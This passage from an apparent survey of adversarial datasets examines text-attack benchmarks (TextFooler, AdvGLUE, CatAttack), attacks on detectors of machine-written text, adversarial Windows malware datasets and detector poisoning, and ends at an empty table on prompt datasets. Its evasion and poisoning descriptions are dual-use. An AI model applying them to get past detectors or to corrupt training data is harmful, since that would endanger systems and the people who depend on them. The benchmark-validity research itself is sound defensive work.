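TextFooler measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original word and its substitute, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It rejects the substitute if the similarity is below a threshold. Ordinary word embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so antonyms can score as similar. For example, film reviewers use "excellent" and "terrible" in much the same sentences. TextFooler therefore uses embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It also uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare whole sentences. The encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark, so they are useful on average but can still be wrong for many individual sentences.

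The thresholds strongly affect the reported success rate. TextFooler accepted word substitutes with a similarity of 0.5, while an earlier method, GeneticAttack, required 0.75. TextFooler's published success rate was higher, but when Morris and colleagues gave both methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack did better. It succeeded 95.0% of the time against 91.1% under loose constraints, and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones. TextFooler's advantage had come from looser checks, not a better search. (It is much cheaper, though. Under the strict constraints it needed about 27 queries per text, and GeneticAttack needed more than 4,400.)

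### Adversarial SQuAD

Adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang published in 2017, avoids most of these problems by leaving the original words alone. SQuAD is a reading test in which a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles an answer but is about something else. For a question about the date of the Super Bowl, the added sentence might give the date of the "Champ Bowl". The real answer is still in the paragraph, so the correct answer stays the same. The clean sample is the paragraph without the added sentence.

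The added sentence could still accidentally contradict the correct answer. Jia and Liang generated the sentences by rule, then had crowd workers correct them and remove any that were ungrammatical or incompatible with the correct answer. The average F1 score of 16 published models, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. That test used whichever of several added sentences lowered each model's score most.

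Jia and Liang also tested people, whose score fell from about 93% to 89% when the added sentence was chosen at random. This control shows that the altered paragraphs were still answerable. The models of 2017 are obsolete, but later datasets reused both the method and some of the sentences.

### How Adversarial GLUE combines fourteen attacks

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied many attacks to the same tasks and had people check the results. The dataset, usually called AdvGLUE, is based on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests:

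- SST-2: decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
- QQP: decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.
- MNLI: decide how a statement relates to a passage, as in Adversarial NLI.
- RTE: decide whether one sentence follows from another, with only "yes" and "no" as answers.
- QNLI: decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Wang and colleagues used GLUE's development sets as clean samples, taking 1,000 cases from each of the larger sets. They used fourteen attack methods, which fall into three groups.

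| Kind of attack | Methods | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to words | TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CompAttack | 2,546 |
| Changes to sentences | Three that rephrase (SCPN, T3, AdvFever) and two that add distracting text (StressTest, CheckList) | 1,685 |
| Items from human-made sets and templates | CheckList, StressTest, Adversarial NLI, Adversarial SQuAD | 747 |

CheckList and StressTest appear twice because each supplies both distracting text and separate test items. BERT-ATTACK hides a word and uses the language model BERT to generate replacements that fit the context. SememePSO takes replacements from a dictionary of word meanings, and CompAttack combines several kinds of change.

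The surrogate models were BERT, its successor RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues kept a generated sample only if it fooled all three. They then discarded word-level samples with more than 15% of the words changed, and for each sentence-level attack kept the samples most similar to the original. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining sample, which stayed in the dataset if at least four of them chose the original label.

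#### What the filters removed

Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the automatically generated samples changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their own breakdown doesn't support that description. The table gives the share of successful word-level attacks removed at each stage, averaged over the five methods.

| Task | Didn't fool all surrogates | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
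|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Most samples were removed before anyone read them, including those that failed to fool a second model, which doesn't show whether a sentence kept its meaning. The annotators removed only 10% to 14% of all samples, but that was 53% to 71% of the ones they read. The second range is more informative, and it is high, especially since these samples had already passed the limit on changed words.

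The agreement scores also suggest that the edits damaged the meaning of the texts. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On clean GLUE items, the qualified workers had a kappa between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the task. On the adversarial samples before human filtering, it was between 0.11 and 0.38. TextBugger, which misspells words, did the least harm of the word-level methods, with the highest kappa on every task, usually by a wide margin.

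Wang and colleagues also report "human accuracy" of 85% to 92% on the filtered samples, measured as how often one randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority. Because they had kept only samples on which at least four of the five annotators agreed, this figure should be about 80% or more regardless, so it isn't independent evidence of quality.

The dataset still seems to contain some invalid pairs. One example in the paper starts from two questions that are not equivalent, "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" A paraphrasing attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The dataset's label is still "not equivalent", so the surrogates' answer of "equivalent" counts as an error. But the attack changed the age in the first question to match the second, so the surrogates appear to be right.

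#### The final set

The test set has 4,978 items, which Wang and colleagues keep hidden. Researchers submit a model and receive its scores. Another 738 items are public.

The human check covered only part of the test set. Wang and colleagues exempted the distracting additions and the items from human-made sets, reasoning that they were valid by definition or that people had already checked them. These 1,760 items make up 35% of the test set. The 747 items from human-made sets also have no clean version in GLUE. For instance, AdvGLUE takes the question and the distracting sentence from Adversarial SQuAD but not the paragraph, so it loses the clean and adversarial pair that the original dataset contained.

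### Scores in 2021 and since

All the models that Wang and colleagues tested did much worse on AdvGLUE than on GLUE.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA (Large) | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa (Large) | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 (Large) | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa (Large) | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

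The difference between the GLUE and AdvGLUE scores doesn't come from matched pairs. The GLUE column covers the whole development sets, whereas AdvGLUE contains altered versions of only some of those items, along with others from elsewhere. The filter also affects the ranking, because every generated sample had to fool BERT and RoBERTa. The low scores of freshly trained copies of those models therefore partly result from this selection.

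ELECTRA is better evidence that the weaknesses are shared, because it wasn't a surrogate and still had a lower average than RoBERTa. But its low average comes entirely from MNLI and RTE, and it matched or slightly outperformed RoBERTa on the other three tasks. Its 23% on RTE is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

Training methods designed for robustness made little difference. SMART raised RoBERTa's average score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4, and FreeLB raised RoBERTa's by only 0.3.

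More recent language models do better, although no scores are directly comparable. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing language models, includes AdvGLUE and added newer models in August 2026 (*aiXamine*, 2026). The table shows the accuracy of selected models in percent, with a simple average of the five tasks.

| Model | Results published | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | RTE | SST-2 | Average |
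|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2025 | 50.4 | 77.0 | 71.8 | 90.1 | 66.2 | 71.1 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 53.7 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 2025 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 75.6 | 91.4 | 63.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2026 | 51.2 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 84.0 | 56.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 66.9 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 68.2 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 2026 | 86.8 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

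The platform almost certainly computes these scores on 576 public items, not the 4,978 hidden ones, because the percentages match the sizes of the public sets (148 items for SST-2, 78 for QQP, and so on, with 121 of the 283 for MNLI). Those items have been online with their answers since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. The sets are also small, so a single QQP item changes that task's score by 1.3 points, and the standard error on each task is roughly three to five points.

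The published tables give no scores on the clean versions of the questions, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate from them. Gemini 3 scores 85%, but the 15% it gets wrong may include questions it would also get wrong in their original form and invalid pairs on which its answer is reasonable.

Some low scores probably have little to do with the attacks. Deniz and colleagues report 0% on both RTE and SST-2 for a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. Each task has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The model more likely failed to answer in the format that the scoring software expected. Running the model on the clean samples would have exposed the problem.

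### When the model's new answer may be right

A researcher who treats a changed prediction as a failure of the model relies on three premises:

1. The model answered the original text correctly.
2. The correct answer to the edited text is the same.
3. The model gave a different answer to the edited text.

Anyone can check from a model's outputs whether an edit changed its answer. The dispute is about whether the correct answer stayed the same. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, a model that answers "negative" is right, but its answer is wrongly counted as a failure. *TCAB* (2022), which describes a large collection of text attacks, gives an example in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", changing the true sentiment from negative to positive.

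The search favours substitutes that change the meaning, because an attack tries many words and keeps one that changes the prediction. Any candidates that reverse the sentiment are the most likely to do that. Against a perfect classifier, every successful attack would be false, since the prediction would change only when the correct label did. As models improve, the share of false successes should therefore rise unless the checks on meaning improve too.

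#### What people say about the edits

Researchers who create attacks have usually reported good results from human judges. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, judges compared altered sentences with the originals, using 100 from film reviews and 100 from SNLI, a set of statements about image captions. They scored each pair 1 for "similar", 0.5 for "ambiguous" or 0 for "dissimilar". The average was 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

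Morris and colleagues instead asked judges whether the changes made by TextFooler and GeneticAttack preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 over three datasets and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. On the same kind of film-review sentences that had scored 0.91 for similarity, TextFooler averaged 3.37, or about 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

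They argue that people may call two sentences similar just because most of the words are the same. That seems right, and it probably explains much of the gap. But the studies also attacked different models. The earlier similarity test on film reviews used an older, simpler network than BERT, and fooling that network may have taken fewer or milder edits.

Other studies that asked about meaning also found problems. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers rated on a seven-point scale whether word substitutions preserved the meaning, seeing the words either alone or in context. For every attack and in both conditions, they tended to disagree that the meaning was preserved. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people gave altered texts an average of 2.11 out of 4 for preserving the meaning and 2.60 for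 clarity. The average for meaning varied substantially between attacks, from 1.7 to 2.67.

None of these ratings directly measures how many labels changed. A reader could reasonably give a low mark to "a superb comedy" as a substitute for "a superb thriller", and the pair would still be valid for testing sentiment. Counting every pair with a low rating for meaning as invalid therefore overstates the number of invalid pairs.

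Asking people for the label is more direct. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) did this for 100 altered texts and their originals from each dataset, with five workers labelling each text. On IMDB film reviews, the workers' accuracy was only 2% lower for the altered versions. The originals are a good control because they separate damage caused by the attack from ordinary human error. But IMDB reviews are long, and a reader can usually tell whether the reviewer liked the film even after several words change, so the result may not carry over to single sentences.

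*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people write the attacks. They changed the model's prediction in about half of their attempts, using an average of 10.9 queries, while some automatic attacks need thousands. Separate annotators found that only 58% of the successful texts had kept their original sentiment, so about 29% of all attempts (0.50 × 0.58) fooled the model without changing the sentiment.

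#### Three ways to respond

One response is to tighten the automatic checks. Morris and colleagues modified TextFooler to reject grammatical errors and to require a similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, thresholds they had chosen using human ratings. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4 on all three datasets that people rated. Judges also found the edits harder to spot. They correctly identified 58.8% of texts as real or altered, compared with 69.2% for the original attack and the 50% expected from guessing.

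Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. The similarity thresholds caused nearly all of the fall. Removing the word-similarity threshold raised the rate to 53–87%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

Some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because a strict threshold also rejects good substitutes that happen to score 0.85. The low rates show only what this attack can do under these constraints, and a cleverer attacker might do better. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to current synonym attacks and leave open how BERT would perform on careful paraphrases. Still, the original rates of around 90% greatly overstated how often a synonym that preserves the meaning fools BERT.

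Human filtering, as in AdvGLUE, avoids relying on a similarity score, but it costs more and still lets some errors through. Annotators also need to judge the original texts as a control, because they disagree about clean sentences too.

The remaining option is to report validity alongside the success rate. People label both versions of a random sample of pairs without knowing which is which, and an attack counts as successful only if the correct answer stayed the same. The 29% figure above comes from a rough version of this calculation. Labeling a sample takes little work compared with filtering a whole dataset, and it lets readers see how much of a success rate depends on disputed labels.

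Invalid pairs can also cause problems in training. From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler generated 7,382 adversarial samples and the stricter version generated 825. Adding TextFooler's samples to BERT's training data slightly lowered its accuracy on clean text, while adding the stricter version's samples slightly raised it. Wrong labels plausibly explain the difference, though the two sets also differ greatly in size. Neither set made BERT noticeably more robust to the attacks.

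### Pairs whose answer is meant to change

Some datasets deliberately contain small edits that change the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020. They asked experts, often the makers of the original datasets, to make small edits to test items from ten language datasets, usually so that the label changed. Models did worse on the edited items, by up to 25 percentage points.

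Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had earlier asked crowd workers to make as few changes as possible to film reviews and inference problems so that a different label became correct. They called the results counterfactual revisions. Classifiers trained only on the originals often failed on the revised texts, which suggests that the classifiers had relied on words that merely correlated with a label.

In a contrast pair, a small edit changes the correct answer, so it is not an adversarial pair by the definition used here. Contrast pairs test whether a model misses edits that matter. A model that ignored every small edit would never be fooled by a valid adversarial pair, but it would give the same answer to both sides of a contrast pair and get at least one wrong. A robust model has to notice "not" and overlook the misspelling in "fo01ish", so the two kinds of dataset are most useful together.

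Contrast sets need a score for the whole group. Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent on a set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly. A model that gets 80% of the originals and 80% of the edited items right could be consistent on anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs.

### RAID for machine-written text

A label can also describe something other than a text's meaning. RAID, which Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, tests detectors that classify texts as written by a person or a language model. It is unrelated to the image dataset of the same name. The text dataset contains more than six million generated texts from 11 language models in eight subject areas, and its 11 attacks include misspellings, synonyms, paraphrases and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.

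A change of meaning doesn't necessarily invalidate these pairs. One attack swaps numbers in the text, which may make it false, but a language model still wrote it. Paraphrased text can be harder to label. Machine-written text is still machine-written after a machine paraphrases it, but if a person thoroughly rewrites it, the result has two authors, and a dataset needs a rule for labelling such cases.

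RAID gives every altered text the identifier of its source text, so users can match the two versions and check whether an attack made a detector miss a text it had caught before. Dugan and colleagues compare detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 5%, so each one wrongly flags 5% of human-written texts. Without a fixed rate, a detector could seem robust by flagging almost everything.

### Newer pairs from mathematics

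Mathematics problems suit this kind of test because the answer is usually a number that people can verify. In 2025, Rajeev and colleagues published CatAttack, which adds an irrelevant sentence to a problem, much as Adversarial SQuAD does to a paragraph. The clean sample is the problem without that sentence. Adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer from the reasoning models tested. Rajeev and colleagues found the sentences using the cheaper DeepSeek V3 and then tried them on models such as DeepSeek-R1, so CatAttack also tests whether the attack transfers between models.

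MATH-Perturb, which Huang and colleagues published the same year, is closer to a contrast set. They made two edited versions of each of 279 difficult problems. One can be solved the same way as the original, and the other looks similar but needs a different method. Several models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, did markedly worse on the versions that needed a new method. The original tests whether a model can solve that kind of problem, and the edited version tests whether it notices the change.

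## Malware datasets and whether the program still works

In a malware dataset, the clean sample in each pair is a malicious program that nobody has yet altered to evade a detector. The adversarial sample is an altered version of the same program that the detector wrongly classifies as harmless. The correct label for both is "malicious", but this holds for the altered version only if it still runs and does harm. If the attack broke the program, a detector that classifies it as harmless is correct, and the pair is invalid.

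*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) suggests that the need to keep the program working may be the main difference between attacks on malware detectors and attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph to another valid colour and still have a valid picture, but *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) points out that changing a single byte can stop a program from running. Limiting the size of the change therefore doesn't guarantee that the program still works. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) instead requires that the altered file be a valid program that still runs and keeps its payload, the part that does the damage.

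### Changing the features or changing the file

Many detectors work from a list of numbers, called features, computed from the program. The standard list for Windows programs comes from EMBER, which Anderson and Roth published in 2018. Its 2,381 features describe such things as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs and which functions the program imports from libraries. EMBER is also the name of a dataset of about 1.1 million files described in this way, and of a classifier trained on it that scores each file from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious). Its successor, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), has 2,568 features and much newer files.

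A feature-space attack changes the numbers that describe a program to the detector, while a problem-space attack changes the program itself. Feature-space attacks are easier because an attacker can often use the same gradient methods as for images, but the new numbers may not describe any possible program. For example, EMBER's features include a count of the imported functions and a record of which functions they are. An attack could lower the count without changing the record, but no real file could match the result. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), there is usually no way to work back from a list of features to a program.

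Even when a suitable program exists, building it tends to change other features too. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the features of the altered program z′ as

φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η

Here φ computes the features, z is the original program and δ is the change the attacker wanted. The last term, η, covers the side effects of keeping the program valid. For example, an attacker who adds a function call to change one feature must also give the call valid inputs and include any code it depends on, which changes other features. These side effects can help or hinder the attack, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

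Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an adversarial program can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the detector. Such a change doesn't guarantee that an adversarial program exists, so tests on altered features alone can make a detector look more vulnerable to real files than it is. MalGAN, an attack on features, got past several simple detectors almost every time. But Kozák, Jureček and colleagues note in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) that MalGAN's inventors gave no method for turning the altered features back into programs.

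In place of a perturbation budget, Pierazzi and colleagues ask attackers to state four things:

- which changes to the program they can make
- which behaviour must stay the same, and how they test it
- whether the result has to look plausible to a human analyst
- which routine processing it has to survive, such as the removal of unused code

### Testing whether a program still works

No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically. *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021) describes two ways of dealing with this problem. Some attacks avoid changing any part of the file that could affect how it works. Others run each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records a program's behaviour, and discard the file if its behaviour has changed.

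*Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) counts an altered program as working if it makes the same system calls as the original, in the same order and with the same results, ignoring calls added by the attack. All 18,000 altered files passed. In *Tarallo* (2025), the researchers ran each original and each altered file five times and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases. Some of the remaining differences may be due to chance, because a program doesn't always behave identically from one run to the next. Comparing only one run of each file can't separate these differences from damage caused by the attack.

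The original program has to work, as well as the adversarial version. In *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020), more than 90% of the malware initially collected didn't work, which left 6,037 usable files. If the broken files had been kept, most of the pairs would have consisted of two broken programs.

Kozák and colleagues tested kinds of change instead of finished adversarial files. They applied one change at a time to 100 harmless Windows programs, because malware may recognise a sandbox and behave differently there. They ran each program three times before the change and three times after it, and compared its library calls, the processes it started and the behaviour patterns that the sandbox recognised. A changed program passed if at least two of these three matched, with 95% agreement counting as a match. (The published pseudocode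 is more lenient, since it adds up matches across runs and would pass a program that matched on only one of the three in two runs.)

The table shows how many of the 100 programs still worked, for four tools that generate adversarial malware. AMG is Kozák and colleagues' own.

| Tool | Kinds of change tested | Most damaging kind | Least damaging kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| gym-malware | 11 | 4 | 100 |
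| Pesidious | 4 | 42 | 99 |
| MAB-Malware | 7 | 75 | 100 |
| AMG | 10 | 66 | 100 |

All four tools are supposed to preserve the program's function. The large differences between them come partly from the software libraries they use to rewrite files, because some libraries make unintended changes.

A tool can have a low average failure rate even if one kind of change it makes breaks many programs. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports that fewer than 4% of files behaved differently after one change. Kozák and colleagues report a similar average failure rate of about 5% for the same tool, but one kind of change broke a quarter of the programs. Failures can also accumulate when a tool makes several changes to one file. If each change left 98% of programs working and failures were independent, about 82% would still work after ten changes.

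### The adversarial version of RawMal-TF

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, released what is probably the largest public set of altered malware files. They made it from RawMal-TF, a 2025 collection of real Windows malware from the public repositories VirusShare, vx-underground and MalwareBazaar. One part of the collection has labels for 17 malware families, taken from the file names. The other has labels for 14 types, such as trojan or spyware, derived from antivirus verdicts.

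Košťál and Jureček ran five generators in six configurations, using MalwareTotal twice against different classifiers. Broadly, the generators add unused or harmless-looking content, edit descriptive fields or repackage the program. For each original, Košťál and Jureček kept at most one adversarial file, the one with the lowest EMBER score. They preferred files no more than 1.5 times the size of the original, but dropped this preference if none of those evaded EMBER. They rejected anything over 25 MB and left out an original if every generator failed on it.

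This selection reduced 106,394 candidates to 44,347 family-labelled files, and 96,966 candidates to 33,596 type-labelled ones.

| Generator | Surrogate | Family-labelled files | Type-labelled files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesidious | A model from gym-malware | 21,069 (47.5%) | 8,086 (24.1%) |
| MalwareTotal | EMBER | 9,148 (20.6%) | 9,943 (29.6%) |
| GAMMA Sections | MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes | 6,434 (14.5%) | 8,748 (26.0%) |
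| MalwareTotal, second configuration | EMBER2024 | 3,570 (8.1%) | 1,592 (4.7%) |
| MAB-Malware | EMBER | 3,232 (7.3%) | 3,574 (10.6%) |
| AMG | EMBER | 894 (2.0%) | 1,653 (4.9%) |

The metadata include each file's scores from EMBER and EMBER2024 and some results from VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The vendors' names are withheld.

Keeping one file per original means the set doesn't contain ten versions of one sample that succeed or fail together. Files from the same malware family can still be very similar, so the pairs aren't fully independent. The rule also tailors the set to EMBER. It may have dropped a file that would have fooled a different detector in favor of one with a lower EMBER score.

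#### Working through the denominators

Košťál and Jureček report an evasion rate of 98.4% for the family-labelled set and say that 92.5% of its files are undetected. The evasion rate is the usual attack success rate. It covers only the 18,750 files that EMBER detected before alteration, of which 18,441 evaded it afterwards. The 92.5% covers all 44,347 adversarial files, including those whose originals EMBER had missed, and 41,037 of these were undetected.

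| | Undetected after alteration | Detected after alteration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected before | 18,441 | 309 | 18,750 |
| Undetected before | 22,596 | 3,001 | 25,597 |
| Total | 41,037 | 3,310 | 44,347 |

More than half of the undetected adversarial files (22,596 of 41,037) came from originals that EMBER already classified as harmless, so they are not evidence that the attack worked on EMBER. In the source collection of 44,607 files, 57.9% were undetected before alteration, so the generators account only for the rise from there to 92.5%.

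EMBER classified another 3,001 files as benign before they were altered and as malicious afterwards, the opposite of what an attacker wants. Pesidious, which was not targeting EMBER, produced all but one of the altered versions. Košťál and Jureček deliberately kept these files for variety.

The same calculation for the type-labelled set gives an attack success rate of 92.2% (23,239 out of 25,204) and an undetected share of 93.5% (31,413 out of 33,596). The family-labelled set therefore looks more evasive by attack success rate but slightly less evasive by the share undetected. The two measures rank the sets differently because EMBER detected 73.4% of the type-labelled originals but only about 42% of the family-labelled ones.

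EMBER's low detection rate depends partly on the threshold. Košťál and Jureček counted a file as detected if its score reached 0.871, a level meant to keep false alarms below 0.1%. They took this threshold from results for the 2017 version of EMBER and didn't recheck it for the 2018 version they used. Anyone testing a different detector should also run it on the originals, because the 18,750 files that EMBER detected are the right denominator only for EMBER.

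#### What the files can and can't be used for

The most serious limitation is that Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether the altered programs still work, which they considered beyond the project's scope. They relied on the generators' design instead, though they acknowledged that generators sometimes produce faulty files. Pesidious made nearly half of the family-labelled set, and when Kozák and colleagues tested one type of change it makes, only 42 of 100 programs still worked. MAB-Malware and AMG did better in that test, but together they made only 9% of the family-labelled files and 16% of the type-labelled ones. The test didn't cover GAMMA Sections or MalwareTotal.

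These figures mean that some of the evasions may be invalid, but they don't give a failure rate for the dataset, because the mix of changes differs from file to file. Since the dataset contains the programs themselves, a user could run a random sample of pairs in a sandbox, several times each, and report the share of pairs in which both programs still behave alike.

Pesidious also returned the same output for different inputs 332 times in the family-labelled set and 2,143 times in the type-labelled set. It returned the original file unchanged another 59 times in the first set and 443 times in the second. Košťál and Jureček found and replaced these files during final validation, after they had run their training experiments. They expect the effect on those experiments to have been small.

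Most of the ten leading antivirus products selected resisted the altered files, but some other products on VirusTotal were easy to evade. Kozák and colleagues got similar results earlier when they altered malware to fool the EMBER classifier and scanned it with eight leading products.

| Method | Success against EMBER | Average success against antivirus products |
|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 76.1% | 2.6% |
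| AMG, trained to choose changes | 53.8% | 2.3% |
| AMG, random changes | 36.9% | 11.7% |

Random changes were least effective against EMBER and most effective against the antivirus products, so Košťál and Jureček used AMG in its random mode. Salman, Zhao and colleagues also found that programs altered to fool one detector were generally less effective against others (*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, 2024). A majority vote among their three detectors considerably weakened the attack.

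EMBER2024's classifier was also harder to evade. It detected 97.6% of the family-labelled originals, compared with 42.1% for EMBER, and generators that targeted it succeeded relatively rarely. Košťál and Jureček say that many of their files evade only the weaker classifiers, so this dataset is a fairly easy test for a detector.

Another test used new classifiers trained on RawMal-TF's own data with EMBER's features. Only 26.1% of the family-labelled adversarial test files evaded the new classifier, compared with 72.9% of the type-labelled ones. The lower rate probably doesn't mean the model is robust, because the family-labelled data contain many similar files, and the classifier trained on them caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type-labelled test set. Adding correctly labelled adversarial files to the training data lowered the evasion rates. Adding mislabelled ones worked as a poisoning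 attack. When they made up 0.5% of the training data, evasion on the family-labelled set rose to 92.8%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary files.

### EMBER2024's challenge set

Joyce and colleagues collected files that were already hard to detect and did not alter them. Their dataset, EMBER2024, covers more than 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Its "challenge" set contains 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. They checked files again at least 30 days later and counted a file as malicious if five or more unrelated products then flagged it. About half of the challenge files are 32-bit Windows programs, and the rest include PDF documents and programs for Linux and Android.

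These files are not paired with clean versions. Some of their makers may well have altered older malware to avoid detection, but nobody recorded the earlier versions. Other files may have gone undetected only because they were new. The set resembles ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong, except that its samples were selected using a group of antivirus products. It can show that a detector misses evasive malware, but not which change to a file caused the miss.

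The challenge set contains only malware, so Joyce and colleagues added the harmless files from the ordinary test set to calculate scores. Their classifier's AUROC was 0.9969 on the ordinary test set and 0.9542 with the challenge files. The chance that the classifier ranked a random malicious file below a random harmless one therefore rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

They put more weight on PR AUC, which fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. This score combines the share of malware that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, so it reflects the burden of false alarms when malware is rare. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because half the files in the ordinary test are malicious, against about 2% in the challenge test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the first and 0.02 on the second, so part of the fall comes from the mix of files. The score is still useful for comparing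 two detectors on the challenge set.

### Competitions, Android apps and network traffic

The public material from malware evasion competitions is mostly models and features. The security company Endgame published trained classifiers for its competition, including MalConv and a version of the EMBER classifier, which researchers still use as surrogates and targets. A robust malware detection challenge at the KDD conference in 2019 had a track for attacks on adversarially trained models. According to the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, the organisers share the challenge's datasets on request, as feature vectors without the programs. They excluded attacks that make harmless programs look malicious, assuming that no software maker would want this. Joyce and colleagues mention a good deal of unpublished work from malware competitions.

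Pierazzi and colleagues attacked real Android apps, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They disguised malicious apps by adding working pieces of code from harmless ones. The attack only added code, to avoid interfering with the malicious part. It evaded DREBIN, a widely studied Android malware detector, and a hardened version of it, usually in a few minutes per app. Pierazzi and colleagues shared the code and data with other researchers through a private repository. EMBER2024's challenge set includes another 256 Android files, again without clean versions.

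Some related datasets never contained programs. Venturi, Apruzzese and colleagues (2020) released altered records of network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers, in *DReLAB dataset*. They made small changes to the features of malicious traffic from three public datasets and described the changes as feasible. The dataset contains only the altered records that evaded the detectors, so a success rate computed on those same detectors would always be 100%.

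A dataset's name can also mislead. *WinAPI-AdvMal*, which accompanies a 2026 paper on evading detectors, describes 3,799 programs by the Windows functions they import. Its listed total consists of five categories of ordinary software and 678 malware samples, with no category for altered programs. Like the NIPS 2017 photographs, it supplies starting points for an attack.

### Releasing live files or only features

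Features can't infect a computer, and they are easier to share legally than the programs they describe. EMBER's makers say they cannot legally distribute the harmless programs in their dataset, which include other people's software. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues released features, labels and file hashes (short codes that identify each file), along with code that lets users with VirusTotal access download the files.

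Releasing only features limits what users can test, however. Someone with only EMBER's 2,381 features can't calculate EMBER2024's 2,568 from them, or run MalConv, which needs the program's bytes. They also can't check whether an altered program still works, or whether a working program with those features exists at all. Users of adversarial malware datasets released this way therefore have to trust the makers that the pairs are valid.

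Live files allow all these tests, but anyone who downloads them has working malware. Košťál and Jureček released theirs publicly. The added danger is probably modest, because the originals were already public and most leading antivirus products still detected the altered versions. Publicly releasing a set that reliably evaded current products would be much harder to justify.

SOREL-20M, a collection of 20 million files, includes malicious programs that its makers disarmed before release. Users can compute new features from the disarmed programs but can't use them to test whether an attack preserved a program's function. Pierazzi and colleagues share their Android data on request, with the programs intact. This limits who receives the programs, but other researchers depend on the team to keep granting access.

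## Prompt datasets for language models

A prompt dataset has to state how the model should behave on each prompt, and the tester needs a way to decide whether a reply fits. A tester can compare a malware detector's verdict with the correct label, but a language model replies in free text, and many different replies to one prompt can be correct. If the prompt asks for something harmful, the correct reply is a refusal, which can also be worded in many ways.

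Prompt datasets contain three kinds of pair.

| Pair | Correct behaviour | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
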